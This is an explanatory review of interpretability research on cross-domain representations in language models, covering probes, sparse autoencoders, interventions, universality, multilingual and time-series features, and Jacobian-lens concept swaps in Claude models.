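# Internal representations that carry across domains in large AI models: the evidence, the missing explanations and the prediction of new behaviour

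## What a cross-domain representation is and what would explain one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on books, web pages, program code and scientific papers in many languages, and the same network can then answer questions in all of these fields. A cross-domain representation is a pattern of numerical activity inside such a model that has the same content or function in more than one domain. A domain may be a subject, a language, a modality such as images, or a type of task. For example, a model has a cross-domain representation of "larger than" if it uses the same pattern of activity to represent that relation when it compares two numbers, follows a story about two suitcases and reads a sentence in French.

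### How a transformer works and how developers train one

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, every vector has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that a running total, the residual stream, builds up at every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the update in layer k as two steps:

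h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and the equations leave out a rescaling step. Attn stands for attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the current and earlier token positions and brings over a weighted mix of their information. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of units called neurons that transforms each position separately and nonlinearly. Since every step is an addition, the stream after any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have written, so researchers can ask which component wrote a piece of information and which later component reads it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

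The weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large and varied body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts, often with a long chain of reasoning, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more probable. The result is called a reasoning model. Neither stage instructs the model to reuse anything between subjects or languages. Training scores the model's predictions in the first stage and mainly its answers in the second, and it can reinforce any internal arrangement that scores well.

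### The basic terms

A representation is a pattern of activity inside a model that carries information about something. For instance, after the model reads "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", the residual stream at the last token may encode that the second number is larger.

A feature is a component of a model's internal activity that tracks one property or concept. It is usually a direction in the residual stream. For example, the further the activity lies along a "magnitude" direction, the larger the number the model has just read. Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that this happens because models represent more features than they have dimensions. Some features are curved surfaces, and others belong to the J-space, which consists of sparse combinations of directions that, averaged over many contexts,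 make a model more likely to produce particular words. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if changing it also changes behaviour, but much of the literature includes directions that only track a property.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's activity, for example whether the first of two numbers is larger. A flexible probe can learn accidental regularities, so careful researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real labels.

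A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates the activity h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of the features and almost all entries of z are zero. The standard version is trained to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Given the activity after "Ben's suitcase is larger than Anna's", an autoencoder might return a feature for comparisons, another for luggage and dozens more. Researchers name each feature afterwards, based on the texts that activate it most.

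In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal activity during a run and observe the effect. Steering adds a direction to the activity, ablation removes one, and a swap replaces activity in one run with activity from another. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the maximum of two numbers and swapped activity from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10. The model answered 3. So the transplanted activity carried the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60.

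### Readout, use and transfer

Researchers may mean any of three things when they call a representation "shared". The following three inputs all involve "larger than": the question "Which is larger, 47 or 32?", a story in which Anna's suitcase fits inside Ben's, and the sentence "Lyon est plus grande que Nice" (Lyon is larger than Nice).

| Claim | What it means for "larger than" | What tests it |
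|---|---|---|
| Shared readout | A researcher can read the relation from the model's activity in all three inputs | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Shared use | The model relies on the same direction in all three | Interventions |
| Transfer | Training on French comparisons changes the answers about numbers or suitcases | Further training, then a test in the other domain |

Shared readout is strong when a probe trained on one domain, such as arithmetic, works unaltered on another, such as French, which suggests a common direction. If each domain needs a new probe, the shared readout is weak, and the model could be keeping the same information in different places. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found something like the weak form when they compared how language models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks, including "greater than" comparisons.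 The numbers kept much the same arrangement relative to one another across tasks. But in Qwen2.5-Math the tasks occupied largely separate sets of directions. For most pairs of tasks, the main directions of one accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

Even two notations for numbers can behave like two domains. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes on the open model Mistral-7B to recover a number's logarithm. A probe trained on ordinary and scientific notation together explained over 99% of the variation. Probes trained on one notation and tested on the other explained 56% or 34%, depending on which notation was used for training. One direction therefore worked for both notations, but a researcher who trained on only one of them would have missed it.

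Yuchi and colleagues also show that information a probe can read easily may not determine the model's answer. They asked seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". Probes identified the larger number with 93.5 to 98.9% accuracy. The models' written answers were right 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number. Yuchi and colleagues did not intervene on the models' activity, so the gap does not prove that the models make no use of the comparison.

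Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar gap across separate domains: numbers, durations and distances. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all three had a logarithmic layout, in which 10 lies about as far from 100 as 100 does from 1,000. The layout held in all 16 of the later layers that Cacioli had chosen in advance. Yet both models performed at chance when judging which of two durations or distances was greater. Cacioli also pushed the internal activity along the magnitude direction during numerical comparisons. This had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction in early layers, where the logarithmic layout was weakest, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where it was clearest. The study has a single author and covers only two mid-sized models, but its hypotheses and analyses were registered beforehand.

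Ablation gives more direct evidence, particularly where researchers already know the rule that a network has to follow. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies a transformer that processes nested brackets. Probes can read the depth of nesting, a distance, and the identity of the most recent open bracket from it. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse. Barez and colleagues point out that a null result from ablation needs some caution, because a model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A model can also use information that probes barely recover. In the object-counting vision transformers of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), swapping activity in the middle layers flipped the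 answer, although probes recovered little of the count there.

Suppose that a swap along one direction reverses the model's answers about the numbers, the suitcases and the French cities. Training on French comparisons still might not change the model's arithmetic, because it could adjust only the early layers that turn "plus grande que" into activity along the common direction, and arithmetic problems don't contain those words.

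In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) built a small case of sharing without transfer. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. When addition was the only task, the answers in both languages lay in closely overlapping sets of directions, and the models depended on them. But the direction for any given number in one language was unrelated to its direction in the other. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.015. It rose to 0.843 when a second task was added, picking the larger of two numbers. Properties that the models then learned in one language carried over to the other substantially better where the answers lined up. The addition-only models shared a region of activity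 across the languages but not a direction for each number, which is a form of shared use too weak for transfer.

Transfer between natural languages can also be very small. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, planted invented facts in the pretraining text of bilingual models, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They measured how much one exposure in the other language helped recall, relative to one exposure in the language of the test. For English and Arabic, the figure was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. Practically nothing transferred between two copies of English with separate token sets, even though the token vectors of the two copies had a similar structure, which a linear map could largely align. Gaber and colleagues tested only isolated facts after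 pretraining alone, and a relation as common as "larger than" may well transfer better. Something besides the facts did transfer, since the bilingual models predicted text slightly better than models trained on one language's half of the data.

Transfer can also be harmful. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on one task harmed performance on another more when the two tasks shared more causally important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. Transfer alone is also poor evidence of shared use. If arithmetic problems teach a model to write down both quantities before answering, it may do better on the suitcases without having a shared direction for "larger than".

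### What a full explanation must answer

A full explanation of a cross-domain representation has to cover what the activity represents, the steps by which the model computes and uses it, and why training produced it. Most findings cover the first part and some of the second. Researchers use a probe or an autoencoder to suggest a label, and an intervention to confirm that the activity matters at some layer. They usually don't establish how the activity came to be there or which later components use it. The label also remains provisional. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Its success does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

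Hindupur and colleagues get unusually far with the steps. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reads a request for the maximum of two numbers y₁ and y₂, the size of the first lies along one direction in layer 13, at that number's own position. One attention head in layer 14 attends to this position whatever the number is, and copies the size over to the position of the second number. There the two sizes add up:

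x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles, and the functions f₁ and f₂ increase with the numbers, so each pair of numbers corresponds to a point on a plane. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 respond to limited regions of this plane and compare the numbers within them. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a general comparison and write it along a single direction, which encodes the position of the larger number and controls the answer. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, perform most of this computation, and freezing them greatly weakens the effect of a swap on the plane. The model relies mainly on the straight directions for this task, although the numbers also lie on a curved surface in the activity, which a purely descriptive study might have mistaken for the mechanism.

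That account covers pairs of two-digit numbers in one English sentence pattern. Hindupur and colleagues did not test whether the twelve neurons do anything when the model reads about suitcases or about Lyon, so we know the steps for one domain but not whether other domains share them. The account also does not explain why training produced this method.

An answer to that last question would have to start from what goes into training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients, which are the architecture, the data, the task the model is scored on and the rule that updates the weights. Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight at every step, but Simon and colleagues argue that training is hard to explain because the four interact in complex ways. They compare tracing mechanisms in finished models to biology,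 and the theory of training they hope for to physics. With such a theory, researchers could work out which properties of the text and the update rule make one common direction for "larger than" more likely than three separate ones.

Cacioli offers a partial explanation of this kind for the logarithmic layout. In 500,000 web documents, integer frequencies roughly follow a power law, with small integers far more common than large ones. A theory from neuroscience predicts that a logarithmic code is the most efficient for such data. This match suggests that the frequencies explain the layout, but Cacioli did not train models on text with different frequencies to test this. Riemenschneider and Frank did vary the training, so they could attribute the alignment of their two languages to the added task of picking the larger number, but they used a one-layer network and only 113 numbers.

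### Weak and strong universality

All of this concerns sharing inside one model. Separately trained models may also resemble one another, and Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this idea. Weak universality means that models learn the same algorithms, even if they encode the quantities involved differently. Strong universality means that their representations converge on a common form. If another company's model also copied the first number to the position of the second and compared the two region by region, that would support weak universality. Strong universality would require its representations of numbers to have the same geometric arrangement as Qwen's, apart from a change of coordinates such as a rotation. Neither result would show that either model uses its arrangement for French.

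Barez and colleagues judge the weak version better supported, since similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between models' activity, and recent studies have found those results fragile. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), an early test on small networks, also favours the weak version. Its networks learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, for example one rotation followed by another. All of them used a variant of one algorithm, but networks with the same architecture could learn different sets of representations, and those that learned the same set could do so in a different order.

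The two-way division is coarse. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) splits universality into four levels: whether networks produce the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, and have individual components that do the same specialised jobs. Networks can agree to different degrees at each level. Another model may name the larger number correctly, and even compare by the same steps as Qwen, without having a neuron that corresponds to any of Qwen's twelve. Researchers who wanted to use Qwen to predict that model's mistakes would then have to find its comparison neurons from scratch.

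## Features observed across languages, subjects and kinds of data

The simplest way to look for a cross-domain representation is to run inputs from several domains through a model, record its activity and check whether the same features are active each time. Researchers have used this method to compare languages, alphabets, number tasks, images and series of measurements. Such recordings are evidence that the same features can be read from the model's activity across domains, but not that the model uses those features in each domain.

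### Features in Claude

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) made this approach well known with *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on anything larger than a small transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes features that are active for one concept in several languages, and for both abstract discussions and concrete instances of it. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Features also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. The autoencoders had no chance to learn to merge pictures with words, so Claude itself must already have produced similar activity for both. These individual examples cannot show how common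 such features are.

A list of features also doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose 30 million features stand in for the model's MLP neurons and approximately reproduce what they do. For each prompt, they computed an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. They removed the weak nodes and edges and grouped features with related meanings by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

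In another case, the model had to name the opposite of "small" in three languages. Features specific to one language appeared mainly near the input and output, while the middle layers had features for antonyms and smallness that were active in all three. Haiku had more of these shared features than smaller models did. Features the model uses for addition were also active in texts that require addition without stating a sum explicitly, so they were not tied to the format of an arithmetic exercise.

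These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also describes the replacement network rather than Claude. It takes the attention patterns of the original run as given and includes uninterpretable "error nodes" for the activity that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by suppressing and swapping features in Claude itself.

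*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to a series of models it trained on different mixtures of languages. The models had nearly identical representations across languages and converted them into a particular language in the later layers. This conversion depended partly on a small set of features that were active very often in that language.

### How researchers find and label a feature

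Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and save its activity x, for example the residual stream at one layer. The encoder, which is the first half of a sparse autoencoder, then computes

z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

Each row of W acts as a detector for one feature, b and c are constant vectors, and σ sets weak responses to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps only the k strongest responses. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, a feature counts as active only when its response exceeds its own threshold, which is learned in training. A second autoencoder trained on the same activity may divide it into somewhat different features.

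Researchers usually have a language model label the features, because nobody can inspect millions of them by hand. The model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "Olympic athletes". Public directories such as Neuronpedia offer these labels.

Some researchers also test the labels by giving a language model a label and a batch of new examples, and having it predict which examples activate the feature. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied this test to features specific to single languages and found a median accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 85% of the time on average, but it identified only 64% of the examples in which the feature was active.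 The features therefore often responded to text that their labels did not cover.

A label also depends on the texts that the researchers used. If the strongest examples are nearly all in English, a label such as "diseases and conditions" is a guess about how the feature behaves in other languages.

### One language in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts between the two without loss, so Karne could change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same. Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version was paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases,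 and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and used published autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer to record which features were active at the last token of each text.

To compare two texts, Karne used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one:

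J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an English sentence about a doctor's flight to Belgrade activates features for medicine, air travel, capital cities, the past tense and English spelling. Its Russian translation activates the first three of these, plus features for Cyrillic letters and Slavic grammar. Three of the seven distinct features occur in both sets, so J = 3/7, or about 0.43. J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

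| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian in Cyrillic letters and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Script, wording, language and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

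In layer 31, an average text had about 22 active features. For two such texts, an index of 0.39 means that they share about 12 active features, and 0.13 means about 5. The overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined towards the output. Karne found the same ordering in two smaller Gemma models and in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of autoencoder, although the values for Llama were lower.

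The overlap is clear only at the last token. When Karne pooled the features over all tokens of a sentence, the comparisons were no longer clearly distinct from their baselines. It is also unclear how much of a sentence's meaning the common features represent. The unrelated sentences differ in both topic and claim, so two texts may overlap because both are about skiing rather than because they make the same claim about a skier. A sentence on the same topic with the opposite claim would distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one.

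Karne then turned to the labels. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than, say, an alphabet. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it was not:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
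|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed the two Serbian versions in 30.1% of cases on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. In layer 16, the ratio was 1.4. The gap was widest in the smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters. In the last layer Karne tested in that model, features missed Serbian in 54% of cases and reworded English in 6%.

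Part of the gap between languages comes from how the features were selected. Karne chose features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of the sentence, which favours those two languages, and therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. Neither Serbian script was used in the selection, so the comparison between them avoids this bias. In layer 53, features failed to activate on the Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on the Latin text, although the two texts differ only in their letters.

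A likely reason is that the model saw less text of this kind in training. In a large public collection of web text, 40 to 45% of pages are mainly in English, 6 to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. Serbian writers also use Latin letters more than Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the amount of text falls, but Karne did not vary the training data, so this is only a correlation.

Karne also read 60 of the missed cases by hand. In 92% of these cases, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 missed sentences, partly present in 10 and absent from 25. For example, a feature labelled "musical instruments" missed the Cyrillic version of instructions for moving a bow, which does look like a failure to detect the concept. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiators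 and the demands of prisoners. Surprisingly, this feature was active on the English and Russian versions, so it presumably tracks something that its label leaves out.

The miss rates therefore include both features that do not extend to Serbian and labels that never described their features well. Karne was the only judge of the 60 cases, so the proportions are rough, but they still make a matching label weak evidence that a feature has the same meaning in two domains. A miss also does not prove that the model has lost the content, because a related, more general feature may be active instead.

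### Where common and language-specific features lie

Andrylie and colleagues approached the question from the other side and searched for features that belong to a single language. They ran texts in 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with autoencoders on the MLP outputs of every layer and about two million features in total. For each feature they measured how often it was active in each language, converted these rates into shares pₖ that add up to 1, and computed the entropy

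H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy ranges from 0 for a feature active in only one language to ln 15, or about 2.7, for one equally active in all fifteen. A feature also had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other. Only 540 features met these conditions, most of them in the middle to late layers. Features common to nine or more languages were mainly in the early to middle layers.

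The figure of 540 omits language-specific features that are active in fewer than 98% of a language's texts, as a feature for Thai proverbs would be. The features' position in the model is more informative than this count. Language-specific features become more prominent towards the output in both Llama and Claude. The decline in overlap in Gemma's later layers fits this pattern, although the studies used different kinds of feature dictionary.

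### The same arrangement along different directions

Hu and colleagues found that models' representations of the numbers 1 to 9 kept their arrangement from task to task but lay along largely separate directions. A search for common features can miss this kind of sharing. Each task had five sentence patterns, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number after two is three" for order. They recorded the activity at the number, three quarters of the way through each of four models, which were the older BERT and GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and its mathematical variant Qwen2.5-Math.

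To compare arrangements they used Procrustes analysis. It takes the nine points X from one task, shifts, rotates and rescales them to fit the points Y from another task as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch:

M² = min ‖sXR + 1tᵀ − Y‖²

Here s is the scale factor, R is the rotation and t is the shift. The column of ones, 1, applies the shift to every point. If a model arranged the numbers from left to right in one task and from bottom to top in another, the two tasks would have no direction in common, but a quarter turn would map one arrangement exactly onto the other and M² would be 0. The mean M² in the four models was about 0.010. It rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when Hu and colleagues shuffled the numbers, so the good fit depends on matching each number in one task with the same number in the other.

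Hu and colleagues also measured how well linear maps relate the tasks in Qwen2.5-Math, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted combination of directions in each task so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation was 0.80 to 0.90 for most pairs of tasks, but lower for tasks about odd and even numbers or primes. They give no shuffled baseline for this analysis, and the method can produce high correlations by chance when there are many directions and few data points. The Procrustes result is therefore stronger evidence that the tasks share this arrangement.

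Researchers may be able to fit a map between two tasks' representations even if the model never computes that map. The digit 3 starts from the same token vector in every task, and earlier work had already found human-like effects of numerical size in such vectors. A model could transform that vector separately for each task without ever converting one task's representation into another's. Digits and number words start from different vectors, but they also ended up in separate regions with similar arrangements. A common starting point is therefore less likely to explain everything, though the starting vectors for digits and words may themselves have similar arrangements.

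### Text and time series

In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) compared two domains much further apart, English text and time series (sequences of measurements). They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series. They sorted the values into 1,024 bins and reused a position in the model's vocabulary for each bin, so forecasting became a form of next-token prediction.

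To look for common features, they trained a crosscoder for each layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one encoder for two models and a separate decoder for each. In this case, the original model read the time series as written-out decimal numbers, and the fine-tuned model read the same series as bins. Only after training the crosscoders did Roger and colleagues run 30,000 passages from Wikipedia through the original model and the encoder. They then looked at the strongest examples for the 30 features that were most often active on the series in both models, and published the four with the clearest links to text:

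| Layer | Strongest time series | Strongest text passages | Share of text passages in which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Isolated spikes | Naval battles with exact times | 10.5% |
| 8 | Missing values | Markers for unknown words, incomplete lists | 9.4% |
| 9 | Volatile series with abrupt changes | Tropical storms | 12.6% |
| 10 | Jumps to a high plateau | Measurements and unit conversions | 14.1% |

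Roger and colleagues suggest that the model reuses general patterns, such as sudden change or missing information, in both kinds of data. The feature for missing values makes this plausible, since a gap in a series and a marker for an unknown word both indicate missing information. The other links are weaker. One of the five passages that most strongly activate the "naval battle" feature describes an aircraft taking off and gives the wind speed and the time to the second, so the feature may respond to precise figures rather than to battles. The "tropical storm" feature is active in about one in eight passages, though probably far fewer are about storms. Roger and colleagues also do not report how often an arbitrary feature would produce an equally convincing link.

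A separate experiment suggests that some of the common structure existed before fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues trained a single linear readout to turn the original model's activity on text into a curve with one value per token, rewarding curves that resembled a real time series. The closest matches to the curves from 1,920 passages included 686 different real series. This number fell to 54 when the model had random weights, and to 4 when random tokens replaced the text. Fluent text gives the trained model activity as varied as real series, at least along a direction chosen to produce such curves.

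But a network can develop such a structure without training on text. Roger and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on time series alone, starting from random weights. In a middle layer, the copy's representations of artificial curves, such as sine waves, were arranged in nearly the same way as the fine-tuned language model's, with a similarity of 0.86 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Much of the arrangement may therefore come from the curves themselves.

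Roger and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on whether the model uses these shared features. When they removed the five components that mattered most for forecasting periodic curves, the original model became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Many, but not all, of the passages where its predictions worsened most were lists or had repetitive phrasing, which would fit a shared mechanism for repetition. One of the five components is the whole MLP of an early layer. Removing it also worsened forecasts of curves with no period, so part of the damage to text prediction may be unrelated to repetition.

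## Interventions that test whether many tasks use the same representation

To test whether several tasks use the same representation, researchers make the same change to it in each task and check whether all the answers change to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) applies this test to single concepts, such as a country that the model has to answer several questions about. Most of its experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some repeat the tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

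### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word

The Jacobian lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the model's vocabulary, including whole words such as "France". It finds each direction by estimating how a small change to the activity at one layer affects the words the model produces at that point in the text or later.

Let hₖ(t) be the residual stream at layer k and token position t. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position t′. For small changes the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it:

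∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t)

The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier vector.

This matrix differs from text to text. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a push towards "spider" may mostly make "8" more probable. In a story about a dusty attic, the same push may make the word "spider" more probable a sentence later. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency to say a word, so they averaged over many texts:

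Jₖ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t)]

The average E covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of text similar to pretraining data, each 128 tokens long. Effects that depend on a particular text, such as the link from spiders to the number 8, should largely average out. For Sonnet 4.5, the derivative stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

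The last step applies the model's own output map, a matrix U that turns a final vector into a score for each token:

lens(hₖ) = softmax(U norm(Jₖhₖ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model output. Each row of UJₖ is the lens vector of one token at layer k, so "France" has a separate vector at each layer.

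An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to the activity of earlier layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final one. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps more reliably on all six sets, and ten passages were enough for it to outperform the logit lens. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors also changed the model's answers more often.

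The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors together can describe any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activity that a few lens vectors, usually up to 25, can produce when added with nonnegative weights. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activity. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and mainly predicts the next token in the last few. The experiments concentrate on the layers in between.

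### Swapping France for China

In a swap, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two concepts in the activity h. They place the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v₁ v₂], where v₁ stands for France and v₂ for China. The amounts that best fit the activity are

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which takes into account that the two vectors may not be at right angles. The edited activity is

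h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. If the activity contains 5 units of France and 1 unit of China, the swap subtracts 4v₁ and adds 4v₂. It leaves everything else in the activity as it was.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this swap to sentences such as "The capital of France is", at every token position and across a band of middle layers. The same swap changed the answer about the capital from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Chinese, and the continent from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes a fourth question, about the currency, whose answer changes to the yuan.

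The swap specifies neither a capital nor a continent, and nobody adjusted it to the question. If the model kept separate copies of the country for questions about capitals and questions about continents, along different directions, a swap along one direction should change at most one of the answers. The matching changes are therefore evidence that both kinds of question use the same representation.

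### How often the swap works

The larger test used four concepts from each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question, and each question was tested on all 12 ordered pairs of concepts, for 192 trials in total. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's most probable output. 76 trials (40%) succeeded. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the amounts they subtracted and added, 101 (53%) did.

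Success rates differed widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. The other 34 successes came from the 96 swaps between months or between animals, and the month swaps succeeded much more often. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept, but the answer for the new concept had often moved up the ranking, which fits the improvement at double strength.

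Failures occurred mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured this presence as the cosine between the unmodified activity and the concept's lens vector, and report that it predicted success well. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. With only four categories, presence may partly be a proxy for other differences between countries and number words, such as how the model stores facts about them. The relation is also partly a result of the method, since exchanging two small amounts changes little.

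The failure with number words may have occurred because the model calculates with small integers outside the J-space, or because it uses directions for them that don't match the words' lens vectors. Number vectors do affect the model's answers in other tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many characters a line of text contained, it answered 46. After they swapped all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties, it answered 65.

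### Concepts that the model works out for itself

The questions about France contain the word "France", but the model also uses concepts that it has to infer. To complete the sentence about the animal that spins webs, it must first identify a spider. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the correct answer for the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

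In one cross-language example, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". It answered with the Chinese character for "big", while the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these English words for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese character for "long". This goes further than the recordings of common antonym features in Haiku 3.5, because it shows that the Chinese answer depends on directions defined by English words. But it is a single case, and the systematic tests did not vary the language.

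The vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", so that the swap inserts the answer directly. If so, swapping the two animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the two numbers. Swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

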